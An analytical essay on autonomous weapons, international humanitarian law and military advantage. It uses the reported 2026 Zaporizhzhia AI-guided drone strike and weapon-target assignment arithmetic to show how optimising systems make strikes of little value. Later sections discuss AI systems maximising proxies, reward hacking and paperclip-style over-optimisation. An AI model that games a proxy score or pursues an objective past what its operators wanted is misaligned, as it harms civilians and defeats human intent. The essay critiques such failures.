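# Autonomous weapons and attacks of little military value: optimisation, proportionality and legitimacy

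## Autonomous weapons, military advantage and the rules on attack

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. A naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it is a simple example, and states agreed limits on such mines as early as 1907. Newer autonomous weapons carry cameras and software that recognise kinds of object, so they can look for targets that nobody has picked out beforehand. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, covers all of these weapons. Under that law, the same number of civilian deaths may be lawful when an attack brings a large military gain and unlawful when it brings a small one. The user, meaning the commander or operator who activates the weapon and is responsible for the attack, must therefore estimate the gain before knowing exactly what the weapon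 will hit. That estimate can become outdated, because the weapon may keep finding targets after further strikes have stopped mattering to the war.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. First reports counted two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A separate strike on a petrol station in the same city, easily confused with this one, killed one person on 9 July, according to RegioNews' *Россияне атаковали АЗС в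 Запорожье с помощью дрона* (2026).

The AI guidance that set the 6 July strike apart became public seven weeks later in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a report for The New York Times. It gave the findings of drone experts, Ukrainian military commanders and the forensic team that had examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. According to them, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the onboard software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to steer round a nearby building and exploded there before reaching its target.

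The investigators had several reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, reports that this one flew in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the petrol station strike was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of object it would attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

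This evidence comes from one side in the war. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting (Outlook India, 2026), and the wreckage that officials showed to reporters came from two other drones. The evidence that Russia is flying drones with no link to an operator is therefore stronger than the evidence about which target this drone had selected.

The strike's military value is even harder to judge. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, which the officials regarded as civilian objects, and on military recruitment centres. Nobody has explained why Russia chose these targets. A trial has some value to the side that runs it, because its engineers learn whether the software finds what they trained it to find. But they could learn that from a propane tank on a test range, so it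 is not a gain from destroying this tank in this city. Such a gain would have to come from another effect, such as Ukrainian forces losing fuel they needed, and the published accounts contain no sign of one.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition given at the start follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. Software or a simpler mechanism then compares the readings with a target profile, which is a general description of the sort of thing to hit, such as the radar signature of a type of warship or the shape and infrared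 signature of a military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user chooses the profile and the place and time of activation, but does not choose the individual object that will set the weapon off and usually does not know when or where it will strike.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Mines do, and so do the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles, when they run in automatic mode. Many weapons with sophisticated software do not meet it. A drone that navigates to a place by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks the target. Nor is a drone that locks on to a target after a pilot has picked it, which is how both Russia and Ukraine have mostly used machine vision so far. Ukraine's newest interceptor drones are a borderline case. According to the country's defence ministry, the operator selects the incoming aircraft and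 gives the order to engage, and the machine does nearly all the rest, so a person still chooses the target. In Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station and the drone selected what to hit there, so the drone meets the definition, though its choice of targets was fairly narrow.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, but a person decides whether to strike. It can raise some of the same problems as autonomous weapons, particularly when the person has little time to disagree with its proposals.

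Most autonomous weapons in service today have more routine uses than the Zaporizhzhia drone. Armed forces typically use them against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, generally in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay in a fixed position, and almost all are supervised by an operator who can call off an attack. Mines are the major exception, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they have done to civilians. The ICRC worries that the restraints on other autonomous weapons are now loosening too, as militaries invest in swarms and in offensive weapons that loiter over an area until something matches their target profile.

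### The rules on attack

Much of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its first rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. The parties may not attack combatants who have surrendered or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless.

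The treaty calls an object that an attacker may lawfully target a "military objective", and the object must meet two conditions at the same time. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Tanks, fighter aircraft and military radars contribute by their nature. A hotel contributes by its use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

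The second part of the definition of a military objective, that destroying the object must offer a definite military advantage, gets less attention than the first but bears more directly on attacks of little value. In the ICRC's reading, an object whose destruction does not yet offer this advantage, or no longer does, is not a military objective, and attacking it is unlawful even if no civilian is nearby. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a target during the journey but ordinarily not afterwards. The status of objects that are military by nature is much more stable, which is why the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against them.

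The test gives a fairly clear result for Zaporizhzhia on the facts so far public. A petrol station that fuelled army vehicles might make an effective contribution to military action through its use. It would then matter whether losing the propane tanks, as opposed to the petrol or the pumps, would hamper those vehicles. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the treaty presumes that it is civilian. If the tanks had no military role, aiming at them was unlawful, and the question of how much harm to bystanders the attack could justify does not arise.

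That question falls under the rule of proportionality, which applies when the target is lawful. The rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or combined, to be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the Protocol. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a narrower test for war crimes in international conflicts, under which the attacker must know that the harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage.

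Because the rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", an attack is judged on the information reasonably available when the decision was made, and its outcome does not determine whether it was lawful. For an autonomous weapon, the ICRC places that decision at activation. The user has to be satisfied about every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes that a careful person would foresee.

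Only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts against an attack in the proportionality test. According to the ICRC's online casebook, attackers may target combatants and fighters directly, and the limit on excessive harm concerns the incidental effect on civilians. A strike that kills thirty soldiers in a trench with no civilian in reach therefore passes the test, however little it contributes to the war. Passing the test does not settle whether there are other legal or ethical objections to the strike.

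Finally, an attacker must take precautions, which means doing what is practicable to spare civilians. The duties include:

- verifying that the target is a military objective;
- choosing weapons and methods that keep incidental harm down;
- giving advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, where circumstances permit;
- calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm will be excessive.

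When attacking any of several military objectives would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must also choose the one expected to put civilians in the least danger. Suppose an enemy brigade gets its ammunition over one road, and destroying either of two bridges would stop the supply. If one bridge is beside a block of flats and the other is in open fields, the attacker must choose the one in the fields. To comply, the attacker has to know what military advantage destroying each bridge would bring, and matching an object to a target profile for "bridge" does not provide that information.

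### What counts as military advantage

Under these rules, military advantage helps determine whether an object is a target, how much incidental harm an attacker may accept and which of two targets to choose. But the law defines neither military advantage nor the words "concrete" and "direct" that qualify it, as Gisel observes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the record of a 2016 meeting of experts in Quebec.

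The ICRC takes "concrete and direct" to mean that the military advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", which excludes speculative or hypothetical gains. "Relatively close" rules out a gain that depends on a long chain of later events, and "substantial" sets a minimum size. On this reading, if an attacker can point only to a real but trivial gain, that gain does not count, and almost any expected civilian death would be excessive.

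American doctrine gives commanders more latitude. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also excludes hypothetical gains, and it requires the attacker to believe honestly that the strike will make a "relevant and proportional contribution" towards its purpose. But it does not require the advantage to be immediate, and it lets the commander judge it against the strategy of the whole war. A strike that looks pointless on the day may be part of a deception that succeeds a month later. This latitude, however, makes it easier to find some purpose that a given strike could serve. States disagree about how much of a larger attack's advantage they may credit to a single strike within it.

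Both approaches tie military advantage to what the attacker is trying to do at the time, so it is not a fixed property of the target. Destroying one radar may bring a much greater advantage than destroying an identical one, because the two are in different military situations.

### How commanders estimate it

Legal writers have examined civilian harm more thoroughly than military advantage. Lieutenant Colonel Kevin Coble, a US Army lawyer, tried to narrow that gap in the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025). Outsiders seldom learn what a commander relied on in a particular attack, because the details stay secret. But doctrine is public and officers train in it throughout their careers, so Coble uses it to work out what they are likely to consider. Doctrine is good evidence of how officers learn to reason, but weaker evidence of what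 they do when tired, rushed or under fire.

The first factor is the level of war that the attack affects. Doctrine distinguishes between tactics (battles and engagements), the operational level (campaigns that link those battles) and strategy. Destroying a bridge is a tactical act, but if the bridge carries food and ammunition to the enemy's front line, its loss may open the way for a large offensive, and the commander will value the attack more highly. For the same reason, commanders put a high value on killing a senior enemy leader who supplies direction and resources to a whole force.

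The military advantage of an attack also depends on the type of operation. In Coble's example, an enemy tank stands on a hilltop beside several civilian homes. Its view over the battlefield stops an American infantry battalion of about 1,000 soldiers below from advancing to better ground. Momentum is very important in an offensive, and destroying the tank quickly would restore it. The advantage is therefore high, and the attack may be proportionate even though it would wreck the homes and kill or injure the people inside.

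Now suppose the battalion is defending a town. Its soldiers are hidden in positions around the edge, and an enemy tank comes slowly towards them, again with homes close by. Destroying it would still help, but the defenders have no momentum to lose, and one tank is unlikely to pin down a battalion scattered over a large area. The commander may therefore see less military advantage in the strike, and if the expected incidental harm is the same as on the hilltop, the attack may now be disproportionate. The tank could matter more in a different defence, for example if it were heading for the only gap in the line. The example shows only that the lawfulness of destroying a tank can change while the tank, the homes and the people in them stay the same.

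Planners also look for the enemy's centre of gravity, the source of strength that lets the enemy achieve its goals. In a local battle it may be a tank unit. For the wider campaign it may be the air defence unit that keeps friendly aircraft away. Planners give extra weight to attacks on a centre of gravity, or on something it depends on, such as a fuel port. Once the air defence unit is gone, the centre of gravity shifts and planners have to look for it again. A launcher left over from that unit would then presumably be worth less as a target than the day before, although it would look the same to a sensor.

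The next factor is risk to the mission and to the attacker's own troops. Commanders almost always place a high value on strikes in self-defence because these save friendly lives. The Lieber Institute article cites the Israeli hostage rescue at Nuseirat in Gaza in June 2024, where Israeli forces met intense fire on the way out and responded with overwhelming force, reportedly doing great harm to civilians. The article takes no position on whether this was lawful, and it does not attribute the decisions to an autonomous weapon. This factor may carry less weight for autonomous weapons. A drone with no crew and no friendly soldiers nearby saves only itself when it fires first, and saving a cheap machine can hardly justify the civilian harm that rescuing people might.

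The last factor is time. Destroying a mobile missile launcher is worth most in the minutes before it fires or drives away. Destroying an air defence site is worth most when friendly bombers enter the airspace it covers, and may be worth little an hour after they have left. Slowing an enemy's decisions also counts.

Coble's list of factors is not meant to be complete, and weighing them remains a subjective judgement. In one scenario, a commander is about to strike an enemy leader on a rural road when the leader stops and picks up a hitchhiker. If the leader directs chemical attacks and may not come into view again, one civilian death may not be excessive. In a counter-insurgency, where civilian deaths drive people towards the other side, the same death also reduces the military advantage of the strike. The commander has to redo the assessment within seconds. The user of an autonomous weapon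 can do that only if they are watching and have a means to stop the weapon.

Almost nothing on this list can be seen by looking at the target. A camera can show that an object is shaped like a tank, but not that a battalion is waiting for the hill, that the bombers have already gone home or that the enemy's strength now lies elsewhere. A target profile can give fair assurance that an object is military by nature, which goes some way towards meeting the first part of the legal definition. Whether attacking it would offer a military advantage has to be judged from the user's knowledge of the operation, which starts to go out of date once the weapon is activated.

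### Mission aims, military objectives and objective functions

The word "objective" causes a good deal of confusion in this subject because it has three meanings. US Army doctrine refers to fighting battles "to achieve military objectives", meaning the results that a commander wants. In law, "military objectives" are things that one may attack. Engineers use "objective" for the quantity that a machine is built to maximise.

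The hilltop example shows how the three terms differ. The mission aim, what the commander wants the operation to achieve, is to get the battalion on to better ground. The tank is a military objective, a lawful target whose destruction would serve that aim. The attack would also have an objective function if the commander used an autonomous weapon built to maximise a number, such as the count of destroyed objects that match the profile of a tank. Not every autonomous weapon works like that. A mine, for example, does not maximise anything, and Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

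For a weapon that does maximise such a count, destroying the tank on the hill adds one, and so does destroying a tank without fuel thirty kilometres to the rear, even if that would not help the battalion advance. The marginal military value of hitting the second tank, meaning what one more strike adds to the mission aim given everything already done, may be close to nothing. Whether that tank is still a military objective then depends on the neglected second half of the definition, which is not part of the count.

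## How maximising a military objective produces attacks of little value

Giving each target its own value is an obvious improvement on counting destroyed tanks, because the machine then prioritises the tanks that matter most. Military analysts have worked with such formulas since the 1950s. But a machine that maximises the total value of its strikes can still make many strikes of little value, even when every target value is correct and the software does exactly what its designers intended, because each extra strike adds something to the total.

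### Marginal military value

Let S be the strikes that a force has already made or decided on, and let U(S) be their expected contribution, taken together, to the mission aim. The marginal military value of one more strike is then:

U(S with the strike) − U(S)

The answer depends on what is already in S as well as on the target. In the earlier example of the two bridges on the enemy brigade's supply road, if cutting the supply is worth 50, the first bridge the attacker destroys adds 50. The other then adds nothing, although it would have added 50 if the attacker had destroyed it first.

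Marginal value can also rise. If each bridge carried its own road and the brigade could manage with either, destroying the first would achieve little, but destroying the second would add the full 50. A strike that looks useless alone may therefore be part of a sound plan, and the formula gives a sensible answer only if S includes the plan's other strikes.

U is an expectation, so the commander forms it before knowing which munitions will hit. A second missile sent in case the first misses has some marginal value, even if the first turns out to have hit. Nobody can measure U, because the things officers weigh, such as momentum and timing, do not come in units. The values in the examples below are invented and stand for judgements that a commander has made correctly.

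### The weapon-target assignment problem

Sharing out weapons among targets is a standard problem in operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well. It is usually called the weapon-target assignment problem. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, set out an early model and showed that linear programming, a method for optimising within fixed limits, would usually come close to the best answer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 463 papers for *Current development and future prospects of multi-target assignment problem*, trace the subject to Manne's work on allocating interceptors to incoming ballistic missiles. They note that an attacker can use the same mathematics.

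A year after Manne, the Lockheed analysts denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959) defined the best assignment in *On Optimum Target Assignments* as the one that maximises the expected value of the targets destroyed. One of their models counts only the number of targets destroyed, which brings back the problem of the tank without fuel. The usual formula gives each target its own value.

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the formula in its modern form. Suppose that a target has value V, that each munition has a probability p of destroying it, and that the planner sends x munitions, which hit or miss independently of each other. The chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)^x. The target's contribution to the total is therefore:

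V × (1 − (1 − p)^x)

The planner looks for the allocation of the munitions in stock that maximises the sum of these contributions over all targets. In Norkin's general version, p can differ for each pairing of weapon and target, but one kind of munition is enough to show what happens.

If x munitions are already on their way to a target, one more makes a difference only when all of those miss and the new one hits. So it adds:

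V × p × (1 − p)^x

With p at 0.7, each munition sent to the same target is worth 30% of the one before.

The number of possible allocations grows exponentially with the number of weapons and targets, so software for large problems usually takes shortcuts. One well-known shortcut assigns weapons one at a time, each to the target where it adds the most to the objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for a network of armed platforms with no central computer. Each platform calculates how much its own weapons would add against the targets it can see and sends the result to its neighbours as a bid. The network then accepts the bids that do not conflict. The tests were simulations, but military laboratories are interested in these methods, as two of the four researchers work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

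Software of this kind computes a version of marginal value at every step, so it could report that the next strike is worth very little. But in the basic method, a low value affects only the order in which weapons are used, not whether they are used.

### Ten munitions and three targets

Suppose an attacker has ten identical munitions and three targets: a rocket launcher worth 100, an armoured vehicle worth 20 and a truck worth 2. Each munition has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and the attacker must assign all ten before seeing any results. The best plan sends five to the launcher, three to the armoured vehicle and two to the truck. The table lists the munitions in order of the value they add, which may differ from the order in which they arrive.

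| Munition | Target | Expected value added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launcher | 70.00 | 70.00 |
| 2 | Launcher | 21.00 | 91.00 |
| 3 | Armoured vehicle | 14.00 | 105.00 |
| 4 | Launcher | 6.30 | 111.30 |
| 5 | Armoured vehicle | 4.20 | 115.50 |
| 6 | Launcher | 1.89 | 117.39 |
| 7 | Truck | 1.40 | 118.79 |
| 8 | Armoured vehicle | 1.26 | 120.05 |
| 9 | Launcher | 0.57 | 120.62 |
| 10 | Truck | 0.42 | 121.04 |

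The four most valuable munitions account for about 92% of the expected value, and the four least valuable for about 3%. On average, seven of the ten munitions will hit one of the three targets, but together they will destroy fewer than three. About four of the hits will be on a target that another munition would have destroyed anyway.

The best plan uses all ten munitions because each adds to the total. Moving a munition from the truck to the launcher, or not using it, would lower the total. If the attacker had twenty munitions, the best plan would use all twenty, even though the second ten would together add less than 1 to a total of 121.

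This makes sense in missile defence, where Manne started, because a surplus interceptor mostly costs money, while a warhead that gets through may destroy part of a city. It is less clear why anyone would want to fire the tenth munition at a truck on a road.

Better weapons make the pattern more pronounced. If the chance of a hit rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the machine still fires all ten munitions, but the four most valuable account for about 97% of the total value and the four least valuable for about 0.4%.

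### No cost for firing

The basic formula includes no penalty for using a munition, and each additional munition raises the plan's score, so the best plan always uses the whole stock. Some versions forbid holding any back. Liu and colleagues list the requirement that every interceptor have a target among the usual assumptions of models that plan a single round of firing.

Norkin and Mammadov and colleagues also give versions that subtract the price of the weapons, so the plan leaves out any strike that adds less value than its weapons cost. That helps, but the price covers only the weapons. Mammadov and colleagues suggest that better assignment reduces collateral damage, but their algorithm minimises the value of the surviving targets plus the cost of the weapons. That sum has no term for civilians, so any benefit to them would be a by-product of using fewer or more suitable weapons.

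A small omission of this kind can cause a large loss when the machine has many munitions. Suppose each strike also reduces the net value of the attack by 1, perhaps because each launch helps the enemy find the attacker's position, and the formula leaves this out. The best plan is then to stop after eight munitions, for a net value of about 112. The machine instead fires every munition it has. With ten munitions it gets 111, which is almost as good, but with twenty it gets 102, and with a hundred it gets 22.

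Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove a general result that helps explain these figures. If the machine's score for every plan it could choose is within a fixed amount of the human evaluation, the plan with the highest score falls short of the best plan by at most twice that amount. In the munitions example, the score is wrong by 1 for every strike, so the largest possible error grows with the stock of munitions. A formula that worked well enough for a warship with eight missiles may therefore work badly for a force with thousands of drones.

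### No stopping point

Many mission aims have a point at which they are achieved. Suppose the commander wants the launcher destroyed so that helicopters can use a valley, and would accept a 95% chance of success. Three munitions give 97.3%. The aim is then saturated, meaning that further strikes add almost nothing to what the commander wanted. However, the sum over all three targets can still increase, because the armoured vehicle and the truck are still worth 20 and 2.

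The commander may be right to value the truck at 2, since destroying it might be worthwhile in another operation, or with munitions to spare and nobody near the road. But the sum has no way to represent that the operation is over once the helicopters can fly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general form of this failure, in which a system gets better at its specified task while its behaviour departs from what people required. Making the system more reliable then makes the fault worse, because in this case a machine that sometimes failed to find the truck would be closer to what the commander wanted.

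### From 0.99 to 0.999

Giving the machine a single definite goal does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose its only goal is to maximise the probability of destroying the launcher. Four munitions give a 99.2% chance, six give 99.9% and eight give 99.99%. Each additional munition raises the probability slightly, but no number of them raises it to 100%.

The idea is best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined a machine with the goal of making at least a million paperclips. Even after making a million, it would have a reason to continue, because it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. It could always raise the probability of success a little by checking again or making a few more. Bostrom was writing about machines far more capable than any weapon in this section, but the same arithmetic applies to less capable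 ones.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, if the sole aim is to maximise the probability of some success event, one action is better than another whenever it makes that event more likely, however slightly. They add that the comparison must include any costs and limits that apply to each action, and that a system that learned its behaviour in training may not act as an ideal maximiser would. The argument therefore applies most directly to software that explicitly calculates a probability and searches for the plan that maximises it.

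Commanders can have good reasons to want near-certainty. Norkin adds minimum probabilities to the formula because some targets "must be hit with almost certainty". If the launcher carried chemical warheads, going from 99% to 99.9% would remove most of the remaining risk and might well be worth two more munitions. But applying the same requirement to every target is wasteful, because going from four munitions to six adds about 0.74 at the launcher and only 0.015 at the truck. A fixed requirement at least has a stopping point once the plan meets it, whereas an instruction to maximise has none.

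Norkin also sets out a formula for maximising the probability of hitting every target on a list, which does not include the targets' values. With ten munitions, the best plan sends four to one target and three to each of the others, and the score is the same whether the fourth goes to the launcher or the truck. The chance of hitting all three rises from 88% under the earlier plan to 94%. A machine that maximises the probability of carrying out a natural-sounding order such as "Destroy everything on the list" will therefore give a truck the same weight as a rocket launcher.

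### Values that go out of date

So far this section has assumed that the target values are correct. In practice, a value that was correct when a planner set it may be wrong by the time a weapon acts on it. According to Liu and colleagues, models that plan a single round assume that the number and attributes of the targets stay constant, and ignore changes on the battlefield.

One important change is the success of the attack itself. Suppose the truck is worth 2 only because it carries spare rockets for the launcher. Under the plan above, the launcher has a 99.8% chance of being destroyed by the end, which would make the spare rockets useless. The true marginal value of hitting the truck is then close to zero. The formula still adds 1.82 for the truck, because it values each target separately. It accounts for diminishing returns from repeated strikes on one target, but not for the effect of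 destroying one target on the value of another. With the two bridges on one road, it would count the full 50 twice.

More elaborate models let target positions, hit probabilities and values change between rounds, but someone still has to supply the new values and the weapon has to receive them. In the system that Mammadov and colleagues propose, the whole network shares only an identifier and a value for each target. They keep communication to a minimum because radio emissions can reveal a platform's location. This precaution is sensible, but a weapon with limited contact is also more likely to be using outdated values.

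### Cheap munitions

Scarcity of weapons has often kept attackers from striking targets of little value. An attacker with four expensive missiles does not fire one at a truck, whatever formula it follows, because there are better uses for all four.

The example shows how the plan changes as the price of munitions falls. Suppose the planner can buy any number of munitions, at a price measured in the same units as the target values. At a price of 5 per munition, the best plan uses four, with three for the launcher and one for the armoured vehicle. It leaves out the truck because a strike on it would add only 1.4. At a price of 0.5, the best plan uses nine munitions, including one for the truck, even though the truck is no more important than before. A second strike on the truck would add 0.42, so it would become worthwhile if the price fell below that.

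Subtracting the cost of the weapon therefore restrains the machine less as weapons get cheaper, and the computer modules in the drones from Zaporizhzhia cost only a few hundred dollars each. But cheap munitions are often small, and a small warhead may do less harm to bystanders than a large missile. Whether the total harm goes up or down depends on how many more munitions the attacker fires.

### Checking the results between shots

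Much of the waste in the ten-munition plan comes from having to assign every munition in advance. If the system can fire once, check the result and then decide whether to fire again, it can stop as soon as the target is destroyed. Military analysts call this "shoot-look-shoot".

Suppose the system keeps the same limits of five, three and two munitions, but stops firing at each target after the first hit. Each target is as likely to be destroyed as before, but the system uses about four munitions on average over the three targets instead of ten. Norkin notes that, however high the limit, the average number of shots at a target stays below 1/p, which is about 1.4 here. The system also stops hitting wreckage, provided that its sensors can tell wreckage from a working launcher, which is not always easy from the air.

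Once the launcher and the armoured vehicle are gone, the truck is the most valuable target left, and a shot at it still adds 1.4. If the system works down the list, firing at each target until that target is destroyed, it has a more than 99.9% chance of reaching the truck with munitions left. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the later rounds of such models as assigning the remaining weapons to targets that earlier rounds failed to deal with.

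A system that checks its results will usually finish with five or six munitions left over, and if its sensors then find a second truck, attacking it adds another 1.4. Under the advance plan, most of these surplus munitions fell on places the attacker was striking anyway. The system that checks its results can use them on new targets elsewhere, with different people nearby. But the pause between shots also gives the user a chance to revise the target values or stop the attack, if there is a working link and someone is watching.

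### Where people set the objective

A machine does not invent these values or decide to maximise their sum. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal paper on the duty to verify targets, Sari (2026) explains where such choices come from, describing target selection in NATO doctrine as a process that narrows a large pool of candidates by applying one set of criteria after another.

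The alliance's governing council first decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and the commander issues guidance. Analysts then locate and describe possible targets and assess how much each contributes to the enemy's operations. Other staff check the quality of the intelligence. Validation is a formal review of whether each target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. Staff put forward some of the validated targets for the coming period and rank them by the commander's aims, and the commander approves the final list. Just before firing, the crew confirms that what it is about to hit is the target on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, people go through a shorter version of the same process, often within a single team.

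Analysts and planners set the target values when they assess each target's significance and rank the list. The commander's guidance sets the operation's purpose and therefore its stopping point. Validation makes a lawful target available for attack but does not require an attack, so people can still leave the target out if it is not worth attacking at the moment.

That last choice can disappear when an autonomous weapon takes over the final steps of the process. In the arrangement Sari regards as typical, people approve only a category, such as a certain type of enemy vehicle, and the weapon treats any match as validated and approved. Nobody then considers whether a particular vehicle is worth striking at that moment, unless the user has included that question in the instructions.

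According to Sari, a target may be validated days or weeks before an attack, which is why military manuals require targets to be reviewed continually. In the British manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. Sari expects autonomous weapons to handle only the later steps of targeting for now, because they lack a headquarters' computing power and access to wider intelligence. The weapon would therefore decide whether to make one more strike, even though it has less information about the state of the operation than the headquarters does.

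Weapons differ in how much of the targeting they do themselves. Sari bases one example on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with target-recognition software. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, and the manufacturer has mentioned automatic choice of a second target as a possible addition. Sari imagines a more independent system of this type, which would search an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, rank those it found by criteria people had written beforehand, and divide its attack among them. Such a system would be solving a weapon-target assignment problem in flight, so the points above about costs, stopping points and outdated values would all apply to it. If its designers used an easily measured score in place of military value, that would create further problems.

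### Weapons that match profiles and optimise nothing

Sari's other example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon already in service. It flies to a set area, circles and listens for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known air defence radars and dives on the source when it finds a match. It does not rank radars or add up their values. If fielded weapons maximise nothing, the mathematics of maximisation might seem irrelevant.

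The objection is partly right. Norkin's formulas and the simulations by Mammadov and colleagues do not show that any autonomous weapon has used such an algorithm in combat. Showing that a particular strike happened because a machine was maximising a sum would require evidence from that machine's software or instructions.

But the optimising may happen during planning. Someone must decide how many Harpies to launch, where to send them and which signals to put in the library, and software can help with each decision. Sari finds that armed forces already use AI tools at every stage of targeting, reportedly including the ranking of targets, although no existing system automates the whole process. Most of these tools are decision-support systems. Israel's Habsora, for example, combines intelligence sources and flags possible targets for a person to assess. Sari warns that in some cases the person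 may end up only confirming what the software proposes. If planning software maximised a sum of target values, it could send out ten simple weapons in the proportions five, three and two. Each weapon would match its profile correctly, and an investigator who examined only the weapons would find no objective function.

A weapon that only matches profiles also cannot prioritise important targets. Suppose its profile covers all three vehicles in the example and it attacks whichever it detects first. If each is equally likely to come first, the expected value of its strike is about 28, and it has a one-in-three chance of starting with the truck. A machine that maximises value would attack the launcher, worth 70, and would attack the truck only after better options had run out.

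The Harpy avoids some pointless strikes by breaking off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, since a silent radar is no immediate danger to aircraft. But it will still attack a radar that keeps transmitting after the last friendly aircraft has left the area. A Harpy destroys itself along with its target, so each launch can produce at most one such strike, and the total depends on how many Harpies the user or the user's planning software launches.

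## When a score stands in for military value

So far the target values have come from a commander who judged them correctly. Real forces and machines often replace each strike's contribution to the mission aim with something easier to measure, such as the number of wrecked vehicles and bodies seen on camera. A measurable score that stands in for military value is called a proxy. A force or machine that maximises a proxy can make attacks that raise the score but have no military value.

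Engineers also rely on proxies because reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. In this method, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. In *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, takes an example from a book on machine learning. A program that beat human testers at some Atari video games scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, because a player must get a long series of moves right before earning any. Engineers can add smaller rewards along the way, for example for staying alive, but then the program may just stand in a safe spot.

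Military campaigns succeed or fail even less often than players of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so a designer who wanted a machine to help stop an enemy offensive would have to reward it for something that happens every day. Destroyed targets are the obvious candidate.

### An easy target and a hard one

Suppose a force is hunting trucks close to the front and radio relay stations forty kilometres behind it. The relay stations matter far more, because the enemy's drone crews depend on them, but they are hard to reach. Headquarters awards points for both. The example assumes there are plenty of targets of each kind, and all its numbers are invented.

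| | Truck | Relay station |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one munition destroys it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Points for destroying it | 10 | 20 |
| Military value of destroying it | 1 | 20 |
| Expected points per munition | 8 | 4 |
| Expected military value per munition | 0.8 | 4 |

A crew that ignores the points and divides ten munitions evenly between trucks and relay stations can expect a score of 60 and a military value of 24. If it starts to care about points, it sends all ten against trucks, which raises the expected score to 80 but lowers the expected military value to 8. Sending all ten against relay stations would give an expected military value of 40, but a score of only 40.

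The points table ranks the two targets in the right order, but the gap between their scores is too small. A munition is four times as likely to destroy a truck, so a relay station must be worth more than four times as many points before it becomes the better choice. A machine that maximises points would send every munition against trucks if a relay station were worth 39 points, and every munition against relay stations if it were worth 41. Human crews would probably shift more gradually, because orders, habit and concern for the people fighting beside them also affect their choices.

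Before the crew chased points, its score was reasonable evidence of useful work, and a crew with better aim would have earned more points and achieved more of military value. That connection weakened once the crew began using the score to help choose targets. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. A 2022 machine learning study of four domains, cited in *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that stronger optimisation could raise the proxy score while lowering performance on the intended goal.

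A crew can also raise its score without destroying anything new, by claiming a truck that another unit destroyed or by hitting a wreck again. Better target values would not prevent this, because the problem is how destroyed targets are counted.

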